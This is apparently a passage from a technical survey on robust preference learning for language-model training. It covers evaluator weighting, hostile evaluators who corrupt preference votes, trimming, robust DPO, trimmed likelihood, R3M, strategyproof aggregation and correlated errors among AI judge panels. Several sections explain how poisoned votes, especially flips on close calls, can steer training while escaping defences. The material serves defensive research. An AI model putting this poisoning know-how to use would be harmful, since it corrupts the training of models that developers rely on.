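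Weights amplify the problem because they are log-odds, which have the same trouble with unanimity as vote shares. An evaluator with an accuracy of 0.8 has an 11% chance of getting ten out of ten right. The estimated accuracy is then 1 and the weight is infinite, so that evaluator alone decides the result for every pair they judge. Adding half a vote to both the right and wrong counts reduces the weight to 3.04, which is still more than twice the correct weight of 1.39 and enough to outvote seven evaluators with accuracies of 0.6.

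Bad luck can also make an evaluator's reliability score too low. On MultiPref, Huang and colleagues found that the lowest scores, those under 0.4, belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs, but RGPO still used those scores.

A better approach is to start each evaluator at the group's average accuracy and adjust the estimate gradually as their votes accumulate. If the average is 0.7 and the developer treats it as twenty earlier votes, fourteen of them correct, then an evaluator who gets ten out of ten right has an estimated accuracy of 24/30, or 0.80, and a weight of 1.39. A newcomer gets the average weight of 0.85. When most evaluators have cast only a handful of votes, the estimates will stay close to the average, and equal weights will do almost as well.

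## Limiting the harm from adversarial evaluators

Reliability estimates, including TriTrust's negative trust weights, don't detect an attacker who votes honestly on most pairs and lies on the few that matter. A more cautious approach assumes only that at most a fraction ε of the votes are corrupt, without knowing which ones, and limits how far those votes can move the policy.

### A hostile fifth of the panel

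Suppose the honest evaluators prefer output A to output B with probability $p > 1/2$, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the panel always votes for B. Only the honest evaluators vote for A, so A's expected vote share falls from $p$ to $(1-\varepsilon)p$. With $p = 0.70$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it falls to 0.56, and the reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model falls from 0.85 to 0.24.

The table shows the effect on other pairs when the same fifth of evaluators is hostile. The majority reverses when $(1-\varepsilon)p$ drops below one half, which happens when the hostile fraction $\varepsilon$ exceeds $1 - 1/(2p)$.

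| Honest preference probability | True gap | Share with 20% hostile | Estimated gap | Hostile fraction that reverses the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.41 | −0.37 | 2% |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.44 | −0.24 | 9% |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 29% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 44% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.79 | 1.34 | 49% |

The hostile votes distort the shares in the third column but leave them all far from 0.05 and 0.95, so clipping at 0.05 would not change any of them.

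Clipping helps against an attacker who controls whole pairs. Suppose the attacker controls every vote on 5% of the pairs in a ZPG batch. With a clip level of 0.001, each of those pairs can swing from +6.91 to −6.91, which moves the batch average by up to 0.69. With a clip level of 0.05, the limit falls to 0.29. But the average gap between a policy and a slightly perturbed copy can easily be smaller than even 0.29, so the attacker may still choose the direction of the update.

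### Close calls

In terms of reward gaps, a hostile fraction ε reverses the majority on every pair whose true gap is below

$$-\log(1-2\varepsilon)$$

If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of evaluators always vote for the worse option, and the rest vote for the better one with probability $p$, the better option gets an expected share $(1-\varepsilon)p$ of the votes. It loses the majority when that share falls below one half. The score gap between the options is the log-odds of $p$, so the hostile votes reverse any preference whose gap is below $-\log(1-2\varepsilon)$. This threshold is about 0.51 when 20% of evaluators are hostile and 0.11 when 5% are.

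Zeroth-order methods produce many small gaps because they compare a policy with a slightly altered copy of itself. In Sign-SZPO with batches large enough that the vote depends only on the two policies' average rewards, a perturbation of size μ in direction $v$ produces a gap of about $\mu\, g \cdot v$, where $g$ is the gradient. Attackers who cast a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the votes, always for the worse policy, therefore reverse every update in which the slope $g\cdot v$ is below $-\log(1-2\varepsilon)/\mu$. With 5% hostile votes and μ = 0.1, this threshold is 1.05. Training makes progress while the slopes are steep, then stalls or goes backwards as the policy approaches an optimum.

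A larger μ widens the gaps and makes them harder to reverse. Vote noise and contamination each set a minimum for μ, but collecting more votes doesn't lower the one set by contamination. More votes can even make the majority more likely to be wrong. When the honest preference probability is 0.55 and a fifth of the evaluators are hostile, a single vote favours the worse output 56% of the time, and the majority of a 101-vote panel favours it about 89% of the time.

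The attackers need to know which policy is better. If they always vote for the perturbed policy, they slow training but do not steer it, because an error that is the same in every direction cancels over many updates.

### What trimming does to binary votes

Trimming is the usual statistical defence against bad data. To trim the votes on one pair, sort them so that the zeros come first and the ones last, and discard a fraction β from each end. If the vote share is $q$, this removes βM votes against A and βM votes for A from a panel of $M$, and the new share is

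$$\frac{q-\beta}{1-2\beta}$$

If one side has fewer than βM votes, it loses all of them, so the result stays between 0 and 1. Subtracting one half shows what the formula does:

$$\frac{q-\beta}{1-2\beta} - \frac12 = \frac{q-\frac12}{1-2\beta}$$

Trimming multiplies the share's distance from one half by $1/(1-2\beta)$, which is 1.67 for β = 0.2. As β approaches one half, trimming leaves only the median vote, which is the majority vote, so any lead is treated as unanimous.

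Trimming never changes the winner. In the hostile example with an honest preference probability of 0.55, it moves the share from 0.44 to 0.40, further from the honest value. Trimming also makes unanimous results more common. With β = 0.2, a 16–4 vote becomes 12–0, and its log-odds become infinite unless the developer clips the share.

Trimming works well on real-valued data because a single extreme value can ruin an average. If nine evaluators give scores between 1 and 10 and a tenth enters 1,000,000, discarding the top score solves the problem. (Geometric medians of AI evaluators' scores rely on the same effect.) Binary votes contain no such outliers to remove. One dishonest vote among twenty moves the vote share by at most 0.05, and it looks exactly like an honest vote for the same output.

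### Random flips and robust DPO

The trimming formula does have a use, though not as a defence against extreme votes. Suppose every vote flips with probability β, at random. The expected share is then

$$q = (1-\beta)p + \beta(1-p) = \beta + (1-2\beta)p$$

and solving for $p$ gives $(q-\beta)/(1-2\beta)$ again. Trimming a fraction β from each end of the votes is the same operation as correcting for random flips at rate β. With $p = 0.70$ and 20% flips, the share falls to 0.62, and the correction restores it to 0.70 exactly.

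In the hostile example, the share of votes for A is 0.56, and the correction raises it only to 0.60. If the attackers, who are a fifth of the evaluators, inverted their honest opinions, 30% of them would still vote for A, the share would be 0.62, and the correction would work. Attackers who always vote for B lower the share further, and the formula undoes less than half of the damage.

Robust DPO applies the flip correction to the training loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that a known fraction ε of votes flip at random. If $\mathcal{L}(w, l)$ is the DPO loss for a pair in which the evaluator chose $w$ over $l$, the robust loss is

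$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

On average over the random flips, this equals the loss that the policy would have had with clean votes. Differentiating it with respect to the predicted gap $z$ shows why. The derivative is $\sigma(z)$ minus a target of

$$\frac{o-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where $o$ is 1 for a vote for A and 0 for a vote for B. This is the flip correction again, applied to a single vote. With ε = 0.2 the targets are 1.33 and −0.33. If 62% of the votes favour A, the targets average 0.70, as they should.

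Conservative DPO moves the targets the other way, to 0.8 and 0.2. On the same votes, these targets average 0.57, which implies a gap of 0.29 instead of the true 0.85. The estimate is too small because the flipped votes had already moved the share towards one half, and conservative DPO moves it closer still.

But a target above 1 causes trouble of its own. No predicted probability can reach 1.33, so a network that memorises one vote keeps widening that pair's gap, and its loss falls towards minus infinity as it does so. Ordinary DPO at least has a loss that stops at zero. Robust DPO therefore depends on the policy averaging over many similar pairs. Its convergence theorem makes sure of this by covering only log-linear policies, in which one set of $d$ weights determines every output's probability, and by requiring training data that covers the features well. The policy's shortfall in reward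 is then of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

for $n$ pairs. Flips at a rate of 0.2 multiply the number of pairs needed by about 2.8, and flips at 0.4 multiply it by 25.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on film-review sentiment and Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues after randomly flipping some of the preference labels. Ordinary DPO got much worse at high flip rates, and robust DPO held up better than both ordinary and conservative DPO. Because the flips were random, the tests provide little evidence about how robust DPO would perform against attackers.

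The developer also has to choose ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests values between 0.05 and 0.2 for real annotation noise, and Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation. Setting it too high exaggerates preferences. For example, if no votes were flipped, correcting for a 20% flip rate raises a vote share of 0.70 to 0.83.

### The limit for a single pair

If up to a fifth of the votes in the hostile example may be corrupt, an observed share of 0.56 is consistent with any honest preference probability from 0.45 to 0.70, regardless of panel size, so no formula could have recovered 0.70 with certainty. If the corrupt fifth all voted against A, the honest preference probability is 0.56/0.8, or 0.70. If they all voted for A, honest evaluators supplied only 0.36 of the 0.56, and the honest preference probability is 0.36/0.8, or 0.45.

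A developer can still act safely on some pairs. When A's vote share is above $(1+\varepsilon)/2$, the honest evaluators must prefer A whatever the attackers did. For ε = 0.2, a share above 0.60 shows that they prefer A, and a share below 0.40 shows that they prefer the alternative. Small panels need a wider gap between the cutoffs to allow for sampling error. If the developer skips the pairs in between, attackers can't reverse the direction of any remaining comparison. But the skipped pairs are the close calls that zeroth-order methods depend on, and a policy near its optimum might have hardly any usable pairs.

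### Trimmed likelihood

To do better, a method has to use information from outside the pair. A reward model trained on thousands of pairs can predict how people will vote on a new one, and a vote that contradicts a confident prediction is more suspicious than one that contradicts an uncertain one.

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, build on this idea. Their attacker may inspect the whole data set and then change up to a fraction ε of its records in any way, including the trajectories as well as the votes. Their defence is trimmed maximum likelihood, which looks for the reward parameters θ and the subset $S$ of the data that fit each other best:

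$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \ \max_{|S| = (1-\varepsilon)N}\ \sum_{n\in S} \log P_\theta(o_n \mid \text{pair } n)$$

Trying every subset would take far too long, so the program keeps the $(1-\varepsilon)N$ votes that the current parameters make most probable, refits the parameters to those votes, and repeats both steps until the likelihood improves by less than $\varepsilon^2$. This works when only the votes are corrupt. Because the attacker may also have altered the trajectories, the program first rescales their features and filters out unusual ones.

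If the reward model predicts a gap of 3, a vote for the worse output has a probability of only 0.05, and the program soon discards it. If the predicted gap is 0.2, the same vote has a probability of 0.45, and the program will probably keep it. Trimmed likelihood therefore removes dishonest votes when the gap is large but keeps most of them when it is small.

Trimmed likelihood also discards honest dissenting votes. When it is applied to the votes on a single pair, it removes a fraction ε of the panel, all from the losing side. The table compares this with the flip correction, using a rate of 0.2 for both.

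| Votes | Honest preference probability | Observed share | Flip correction | Trimmed likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 20% random flips | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Hostile fifth | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Hostile fifth | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Each repair is exactly right for one kind of contamination but exaggerates the preference when the votes are cleaner than it was designed for. In the last row, where the attackers have already reversed the majority, both repairs increase the error.

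With many pairs, the guarantee for trimmed likelihood depends on how well the data covers the features that determine reward. In the most favourable case, which Mandal and colleagues call uniform coverage, the pairs differ in every direction of the feature space. If one feature is medical accuracy, for example, enough of the pairs must differ in it. Under uniform coverage, the final policy's shortfall is almost proportional to ε.

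If 1% of the prompts are medical and the attacker controls 1% of the data, the attacker could supply every vote on medical prompts, and no method could recover the honest ones. The theorem excludes this case by requiring a coverage constant of at least 5ε. For single responses with $d$ features, scaled so that no feature vector is longer than 1, the difference between two responses' feature vectors has a squared length of at most 4. This averages to at most $4/d$ per direction, so the coverage constant, which is set by the least covered direction, is also at most $4/d$. The condition can therefore hold only if ε is at most $4/(5d)$. With a thousand features, that allows at most one corrupt pair in 1,250.

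The bound also contains a factor of $e^{2L}$, where $L$ is the largest norm of a trajectory's feature vector. For single responses with $L = 1$, the factor is about 7.4. For 20-step trajectories, $L$ can reach $\sqrt{20}$ and the factor is about 7,700, which makes the guarantee nearly meaningless for realistic values of ε.

Real data rarely covers everything, so Mandal and colleagues also treat cases in which it only has to cover the behaviour of a good policy. Many reward parameters may then fit the trimmed votes about equally well. Their method keeps all of them and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across the set. The weaker assumption leads to a shortfall that grows with $\sqrt\varepsilon$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, depending on the exact condition. At 1% contamination, these terms are 0.10 and 0.32. Under the $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ rate, halving the shortfall requires a sixteenfold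 reduction in contamination.

All of this assumes that rewards are linear in known features. The experiments are preliminary simulations on a large grid world, and Mandal and colleagues leave the fine-tuning of language models to later work.

### Several agents with different rewards

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several agents acting in the same environment, such as self-driving cars. Each pair of trajectories has one vote per agent, and the attacker may change all the votes on a fraction ε of the pairs. The program runs trimmed likelihood separately for each agent.

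The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Nika and colleagues measure the remaining error by adding up how much each agent could still gain. This total is nearly proportional to ε when the data has uniform coverage, and grows with $\sqrt\varepsilon$ when the data covers only an equilibrium and each agent's possible departures from it. Both rates match the single-agent results apart from a factor for the number of agents, and nobody yet knows whether $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is the best possible rate.

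Finding the equilibrium is the hard part because the program would have to check every combination of policies. Nika and colleagues therefore also give an algorithm for a coarse correlated equilibrium, a looser solution in which agents may coordinate through a shared random signal. Its running time includes a term of $(nd)^{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ for $n$ agents and $d$ features. With five agents, 100 features and 1% contamination, this term alone exceeds $10^{12}$ steps, ignoring constants. Nika and colleagues ran no experiments.

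### R3M and sparse outliers

Trimmed likelihood either keeps a vote or drops it. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose a softer method, R3M, that also works with neural networks. It gives each vote its own correction $\delta_i$ inside the Bradley-Terry formula, so the probability of the vote becomes

$$\sigma(z_i + \delta_i)$$

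where $z_i$ is the predicted gap in favour of the output the evaluator chose. A large $\delta_i$ explains a strange vote without changing the rewards. To stop the program from explaining every vote this way, the loss adds a penalty of $\lambda|\delta_i|$, which keeps most of the corrections at zero. For fixed rewards, the best correction is

$$\delta_i = \max\left\{\log\left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}-1\right) - z_i,\ 0\right\}$$

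so the method costs almost no extra computing time.

Substituting this back into the loss shows that R3M is ordinary training with a cap of λ on each vote's gradient. In ordinary training, the gradient with respect to the predicted gap has magnitude $1-\sigma(z_i)$, which approaches 1 when the vote contradicts a confident prediction. With the correction, the magnitude is the smaller of $1-\sigma(z_i)$ and λ. At λ = 0.5, a vote against a predicted gap of 5 has a gradient of magnitude 0.5 instead of 0.99, the same as a vote on an even pair. This cap roughly halves the influence of the most blatant lies but has almost no effect on lies about closely matched pairs.

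The cap also distorts the fit when all votes are honest. On a pair with a 70–30 split, λ = 0.5 leads to a fitted gap of 1.30 instead of 0.85, because the cap weakens the dissenting votes but not the majority's. At very small values of λ, nearly all votes have equal influence, and the reward model learns little more than which output won.

The theorem presented with R3M is really about ordinary maximum likelihood. It sets the penalty to $1/n$ in an objective that averages the log-likelihood over $n$ votes but does not average the penalty. Multiplying the objective by $n$ gives a penalty of 1 for each unit of $\delta_i$. Raising $\delta_i$ by one unit always improves the log-likelihood by less than 1, so the best correction is zero for every vote, which leaves the ordinary maximum likelihood estimator. The theorem therefore shows that a small number of bounded corruptions does limited harm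 to standard training. If $s$ of the $n$ votes are corrupt, they add an error proportional to $s/n$, which is no worse than ordinary sampling error while $s$ is smaller than the number of rewards to estimate. At a constant contamination rate, say 1%, the extra error remains however many votes are collected.

The experiments are better evidence. Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots under three kinds of voting error at three levels each, and R3M beat standard training in 26 of the 27 settings. The kind of error most relevant to attacks flips votes on the pairs with the largest true reward gaps. The table gives the final return as a fraction of the return from training on the true reward, averaged over ten runs, with standard training first and R3M second.

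| Votes flipped | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.15 / 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

At 25%, both methods collapse. R3M's lead is small compared with the performance both lose, and on HalfCheetah it is about the size of the noise. These flips should be the easiest to detect because they contradict the clearest preferences. An attacker who mainly flipped close calls would leave R3M much less evidence for detecting the flips.

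Bukharin and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on two public data sets without adding any errors, and had Claude 3 compare the results with the model before preference training. R3M raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. With 800 prompts per task, each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the gains are plausible but not certain. On summaries, a simpler method did as well, at 62.6%. It trains a model once, drops pairs whose learned reward gap is too low, and trains again, which takes twice the compute.

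R3M gave a positive correction to 1.2% of the dialogue votes and 10.8% of the summary votes. A vote gets a correction whenever its predicted gap is below $\log(1/\lambda - 1)$, so these percentages depend largely on the developer's choice of λ and are not error rates. Claude 3 agreed with the corrected votes less often than with the rest, which is equally consistent with mistakes and with honest minority opinions.

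### Evaluators who exaggerate

Unlike the attackers discussed so far, an evaluator with legitimate preferences may misreport them to get a policy closer to their own taste, rather than to do harm. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. The developer measures success by the average of all the evaluators' true rewards, which economists call social welfare. This average includes evaluators who misreport for this reason, but not attackers.

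One of their examples has two evaluators and two possible outputs, each with two features. The first evaluator cares only about the first feature, and the second evaluator cares only about the second feature. Output A scores (½, ½) and output B scores (¾, 0).

If both evaluators vote honestly, A is worth ½ to each of them, while B is worth ¾ to the first and 0 to the second. A has the higher average, ½ to ⅜. But if the first evaluator votes as if they disliked the second feature as much as they like the first, the two evaluators' opinions on the second feature cancel. Only the first feature then counts, so the training program chooses B. The first evaluator's reward rises from ½ to ¾, and the second's falls from ½ to 0.

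Evaluators can exaggerate their preferences when a program combines votes on many pairs into reward weights. This would be impossible with only two outputs and one vote each, because someone who prefers A can't help it by voting for B and can't vote for A more strongly. With many pairs, someone who mildly dislikes a feature would honestly vote against it perhaps 60% of the time, but can appear to hate it by voting against it every time. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under an existing method that maximises estimated welfare, a single evaluator who does this can in the worst case reduce welfare from near its maximum to almost nothing.

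A training method is strategyproof if no evaluator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ evaluators, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case, even with unlimited votes. Their proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which says that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

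Suppose a rule follows one of ten evaluators, whose favourite output is worth 1 to them and 0 to the other nine, while another output is worth 0.99 to everyone. The rule picks the favourite, so the average reward is 0.10 instead of 0.99. Choosing between two fixed outputs is no better, because both might be worthless. The bound is also tight when rewards can't be negative, since picking an evaluator at random and training only on their preferences is strategyproof and achieves at least $1/k$ of the best welfare on average.

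### Medians of reward weights

Since full strategyproofness costs so much, Kleine Buening and colleagues settle for an approximate version under extra assumptions. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Fit a separate linear reward model to each evaluator's votes by maximum likelihood.
2. Build a confidence set around each evaluator's estimated weights.
3. For every choice of weights from these sets, take the median across evaluators, one feature at a time.
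4. Choose the policy whose worst result over all those medians is best.

The median was useless for votes, but it helps here because reward weights are real numbers and can be extreme. Suppose five evaluators give a feature weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The mean is 0.54 and the median is 0.5. If the last evaluator exaggerates their weight to 10, the mean rises to 2.36 but the median stays at 0.5. They could move the median only by claiming a weight below 0.5, which would push it further from what they want.

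A coordinated group can shift the median further, but only by a limited amount. If a fifth of the evaluators all report enormous weights, the median becomes the 62.5th percentile of the honest weights. The size of that shift depends on how much the honest evaluators disagree.

The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that a policy can adjust each feature independently of the others, so that the achievable combinations form a box. Real outputs rarely allow this. For instance, a longer answer usually contains more information, so a policy can't freely choose the two separately. When the assumption does hold and the weights are known, the best policy pushes each feature to its upper or lower limit, depending on the sign of the median weight, which is the sign most evaluators favor. The algorithm then amounts to a majority vote on the direction of each feature, so evaluators gain nothing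 by exaggerating.

An evaluator may still gain a little by misreporting when the number of votes is finite, because errors in the estimated weights can shift the median. For $n$ votes per evaluator and $d$ features, the gain is at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, times a factor that depends on how well that evaluator's pairs cover all possible policies.

The cost in welfare, again leaving out constants and a coverage factor, is

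$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The first term comes from using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as more evaluators join. The second is estimation error, which grows with the number of evaluators unless each of them also casts more votes. With ten features and 100 evaluators, the first term is 0.32, and each evaluator would have to cast a million votes to bring the second down to the same size. The extra factor of $k$ remains even if all the evaluators have identical preferences. This factor comes from an upper bound, so real requirements may be much lower, but no experiments have measured how much lower.

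The first term also shrinks only if the population's median and mean weights roughly agree. Suppose three of every five evaluators slightly prefer long answers, with a weight of 0.1, and the other two strongly dislike them, with a weight of −1. The median is 0.1, so the policy writes the longest answers it can. If length runs from −1 to 1, average welfare is −0.34, while the shortest answers would give +0.34. Recruiting more evaluators from the same population would not change this.

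## Panels of AI evaluators and correlated errors

AI evaluators, or judges, often cast the same wrong vote without coordinating, as dishonest people would have to, so nine models can supply much less information than nine people. The meaning of the preference probability is also less clear for models. With people, it is the chance that an evaluator drawn from the population prefers output A, but with models, the developer has to decide what varies from one vote to the next.

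### What varies between AI votes

The easiest way to get more votes is to ask the same judge again. A language model picks each token at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a positive temperature, the share of "A" votes over many calls approaches the model's probability of answering "A". If the judge answers in a single token and the provider reveals token probabilities, one call is enough to get this probability.

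The probability that a judge votes for A depends on the sampling temperature. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles the log-odds, so a judge that voted for A 90% of the time now does so 98.8% of the time. The implied reward gap rises from 2.20 to 4.39, although neither output has changed.

At a temperature of zero, the model always picks its most probable token. If the judge is fully deterministic, it repeats its first answer on every call, so twenty calls produce either 20–0 or 0–20, which is one vote counted twenty times. Half-vote smoothing would turn the 20–0 tally into a gap of 3.71, but the single vote behind it supports only 1.10. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) point out in *ROPOLL* that the software running the model, or small differences in how a program formats the prompt, can make answers vary even at a temperature of zero. But this variation adds hardly any new information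 about the outputs.

Swapping the order of the outputs is more useful, because it exposes judges that favour a position. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a judge favours the same output in both orders. Llama 3.3 70B did so on 69% of the pairs in JudgeBench, a set of 620 difficult comparisons. It was right in both orders on 47% of the pairs, so it was consistent but not right on the other 22%. Averaging over the two orders turns a verdict that depends only on position into a 1–1 tie, but it can't correct that 22%.

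A developer can also vary the judge prompt. *AgentTune* (2026) describes a training system for agents that use tools. The system draws a judge prompt at random for each call so that a policy cannot fit one fixed wording. This should help with quirks of a particular prompt, but any bias the judge model has under every wording will remain.

Asking different models comes closest to drawing evaluators from a population, but that population is the set of models the developer might have picked, and its average opinion can differ from people's. If 90% of available models prefer the longer of two answers but only 60% of people do, adding models gives a more precise estimate of 0.90.

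### The effective number of votes

Suppose $k$ votes each have variance $v$, and any two of them have correlation φ. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[kv + k(k-1)\varphi v\right] = \frac{v}{k}\left[1+(k-1)\varphi\right]$$

The first term in the brackets on the left comes from the individual votes and the second from the $k(k-1)$ ordered pairs of votes. An average of $n$ independent votes would have variance $v/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

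$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

The effective number of votes is $k$ when φ = 0 and 1 for any $k$ when φ = 1, as with a deterministic judge asked the same question repeatedly. For values of φ in between, it rises towards a limit of 1/φ as the panel grows. The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it in the 1960s for samples in which respondents resemble each other.

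Repeated answers from one model are correlated even when the model answers with some randomness. Suppose models vote for A with an average probability of 0.7, but this probability varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.4, so most models are nearly certain one way or the other. The correlation between two answers from the same model is the variance between models divided by the total variance, $0.16/0.21$, or 0.76. Twenty answers from one model are then worth about 1.3 independent votes, while one answer from each of twenty independently chosen models is worth twenty.

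Real models are not independent of each other either, and the important question is how large φ is between them.

### Nine models, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main tests used three data sets on which 100 people had labelled every item. In MNLI and SNLI, the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it is to choose the more plausible of two explanations.

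Kohli took 1,000 items from each data set, with equal numbers from the low, middle and high thirds of human disagreement. A judge made an error whenever it disagreed with the majority of the 100 people. For each of the 36 pairs of judges, Kohli then calculated the correlation between their errors. On MNLI it ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.391, so

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1+8\times0.391} = 2.18$$

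with a 95% confidence interval from 2.07 to 2.31. The ceiling for panels with this correlation is 2.56. Five judges already supply 1.96 effective votes on average, and the other four add only 0.22.

The fourth row of the table reports a separate check on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the right answer is known. The last column gives the majority-vote accuracy that Kohli's simulation predicted if the same judges had made their errors independently.

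| Data set | Mean φ | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel scored clearly lower than its best member on three data sets and tied with it on MNLI. This comparison slightly favors the best judge, since Kohli needed the right answers to identify it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI and RewardBench, but on MNLI it scored 68.3%, compared with 72.0% for the panel and about 67.5% for the average judge. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for a developer who can't tell which judge is best, but the improvement is far smaller than independent votes would give.

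All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected, and unanimous verdicts would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time instead of 9.1%. Some of these errors are debatable, since 36 of the 51 items came from the third of the items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. But the effective number of judges was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguous items can't explain most of the correlation.

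Choosing models from different companies didn't help much. The correlation was only 0.05 higher within families than between them, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the temperature left it between 2.15 and 2.18. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, the effective number fell to 1.94.

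Better aggregation methods closed little of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Dawid-Skene, which estimates each judge's reliability from its agreement with the others, raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. This closed 10.5% of the gap, the most that any stable method achieved. On MNLI it reduced accuracy to 70.7%, probably because it treated agreement on shared errors as evidence of reliability. Weighting judges by their true accuracy closed less than 1% of the gap on MNLI. A method that also used the correlations between judges closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

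Other studies find somewhat better results for panels. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues had three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters choose among ten responses written by a much larger one, Qwen2-72B. Averaged over five benchmarks, their majority vote scored 53.7, only one point above the best of the three judges, which individually scored between 52.0 and 52.7. Qwen2-72B scored 53.1 when it judged its own responses. According to *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), voting fails to beat the strongest member when the members' strengths are very unequal. The three small judges were closely matched overall, which may be why the panel did better than its best member.

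Hu and colleagues got a larger gain by removing contradictions. Judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and even GPT-4o produced such cycles on 64% of the programming problems. They combined the three judges' preferences into one graph, deleted the weakest links that formed cycles, and chose the top-ranked response, which raised the score to 57.0. Looking for cycles can reveal errors without knowing the right answers, but only errors that contradict other votes. If every judge prefers longer responses, that shared bias produces a consistent ranking, so this method can't detect it.

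### From two effective votes to a reward gap

At a preference probability of 0.7, nine independent votes give the vote share a standard error of $\sqrt{0.21/9}$, or 0.15. If correlation reduces the nine votes to 2.18 effective votes, the standard error is 0.31, and an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would only reduce it to 0.29. The approximate standard error of the log-odds also doubles, from 0.73 to 1.48. The true reward gap is 0.85, so a nine-model vote on one pair gives a poor estimate of the gap's size.

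These figures are approximate because Kohli's φ describes errors across a thousand items, while the standard error of a vote share concerns votes on a single pair. Some items are harder than others, which makes errors coincide even if evaluators vote independently on each item. Kohli simulated panels of ten people, with labels drawn independently for each item, and estimated 5.8 effective votes on MNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, although those labels count as ten votes when estimating the vote share on one item. The simulated results correspond to φ of 0.08 on MNLI and 0.16 on AlphaNLI, compared with 0.39 and 0.33 for the models. Differences between items can therefore account for a small part of the models' correlation on MNLI and perhaps half of it on AlphaNLI.

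A shared bias towards long answers does not average out over a large batch, because it favours the longer output every time. The formula also treats shared errors as random noise, so an effective number of votes understates the harm from this bias.

A rough correction is still better than treating nine models as nine people. A developer who has measured φ can scale each tally down before smoothing it. A 9–0 vote becomes 2.18–0, and adding half a vote to each side gives a gap of 1.68 instead of 2.94. The same scaling applies when a reward model trains on every vote separately, so a pair with nine AI votes should get about the weight of two votes from unrelated people. Measuring φ requires a set of pairs with trusted answers. In Kohli's data, the estimate of the effective number stabilized after 200 to 300 items.

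### Averaging judges' scores

Many panels collect scores instead of votes. The Panel of LLM Evaluators (PoLL), which Verga and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the scores of several smaller models. Acharya and colleagues keep the panel but replace the mean with a geometric median, and call the result RoPoLL. If judge $i$ gives an output a list of scores $y_i$, one for each attribute, such as correctness or clarity, the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges:

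$$\hat y = \arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^{k} \|z - y_i\|$$

The program starts with the mean as its estimate. It then takes a weighted average in which each judge's weight is one over its distance from the current estimate, so distant judges get little weight. It repeats this step until the estimate stops moving.

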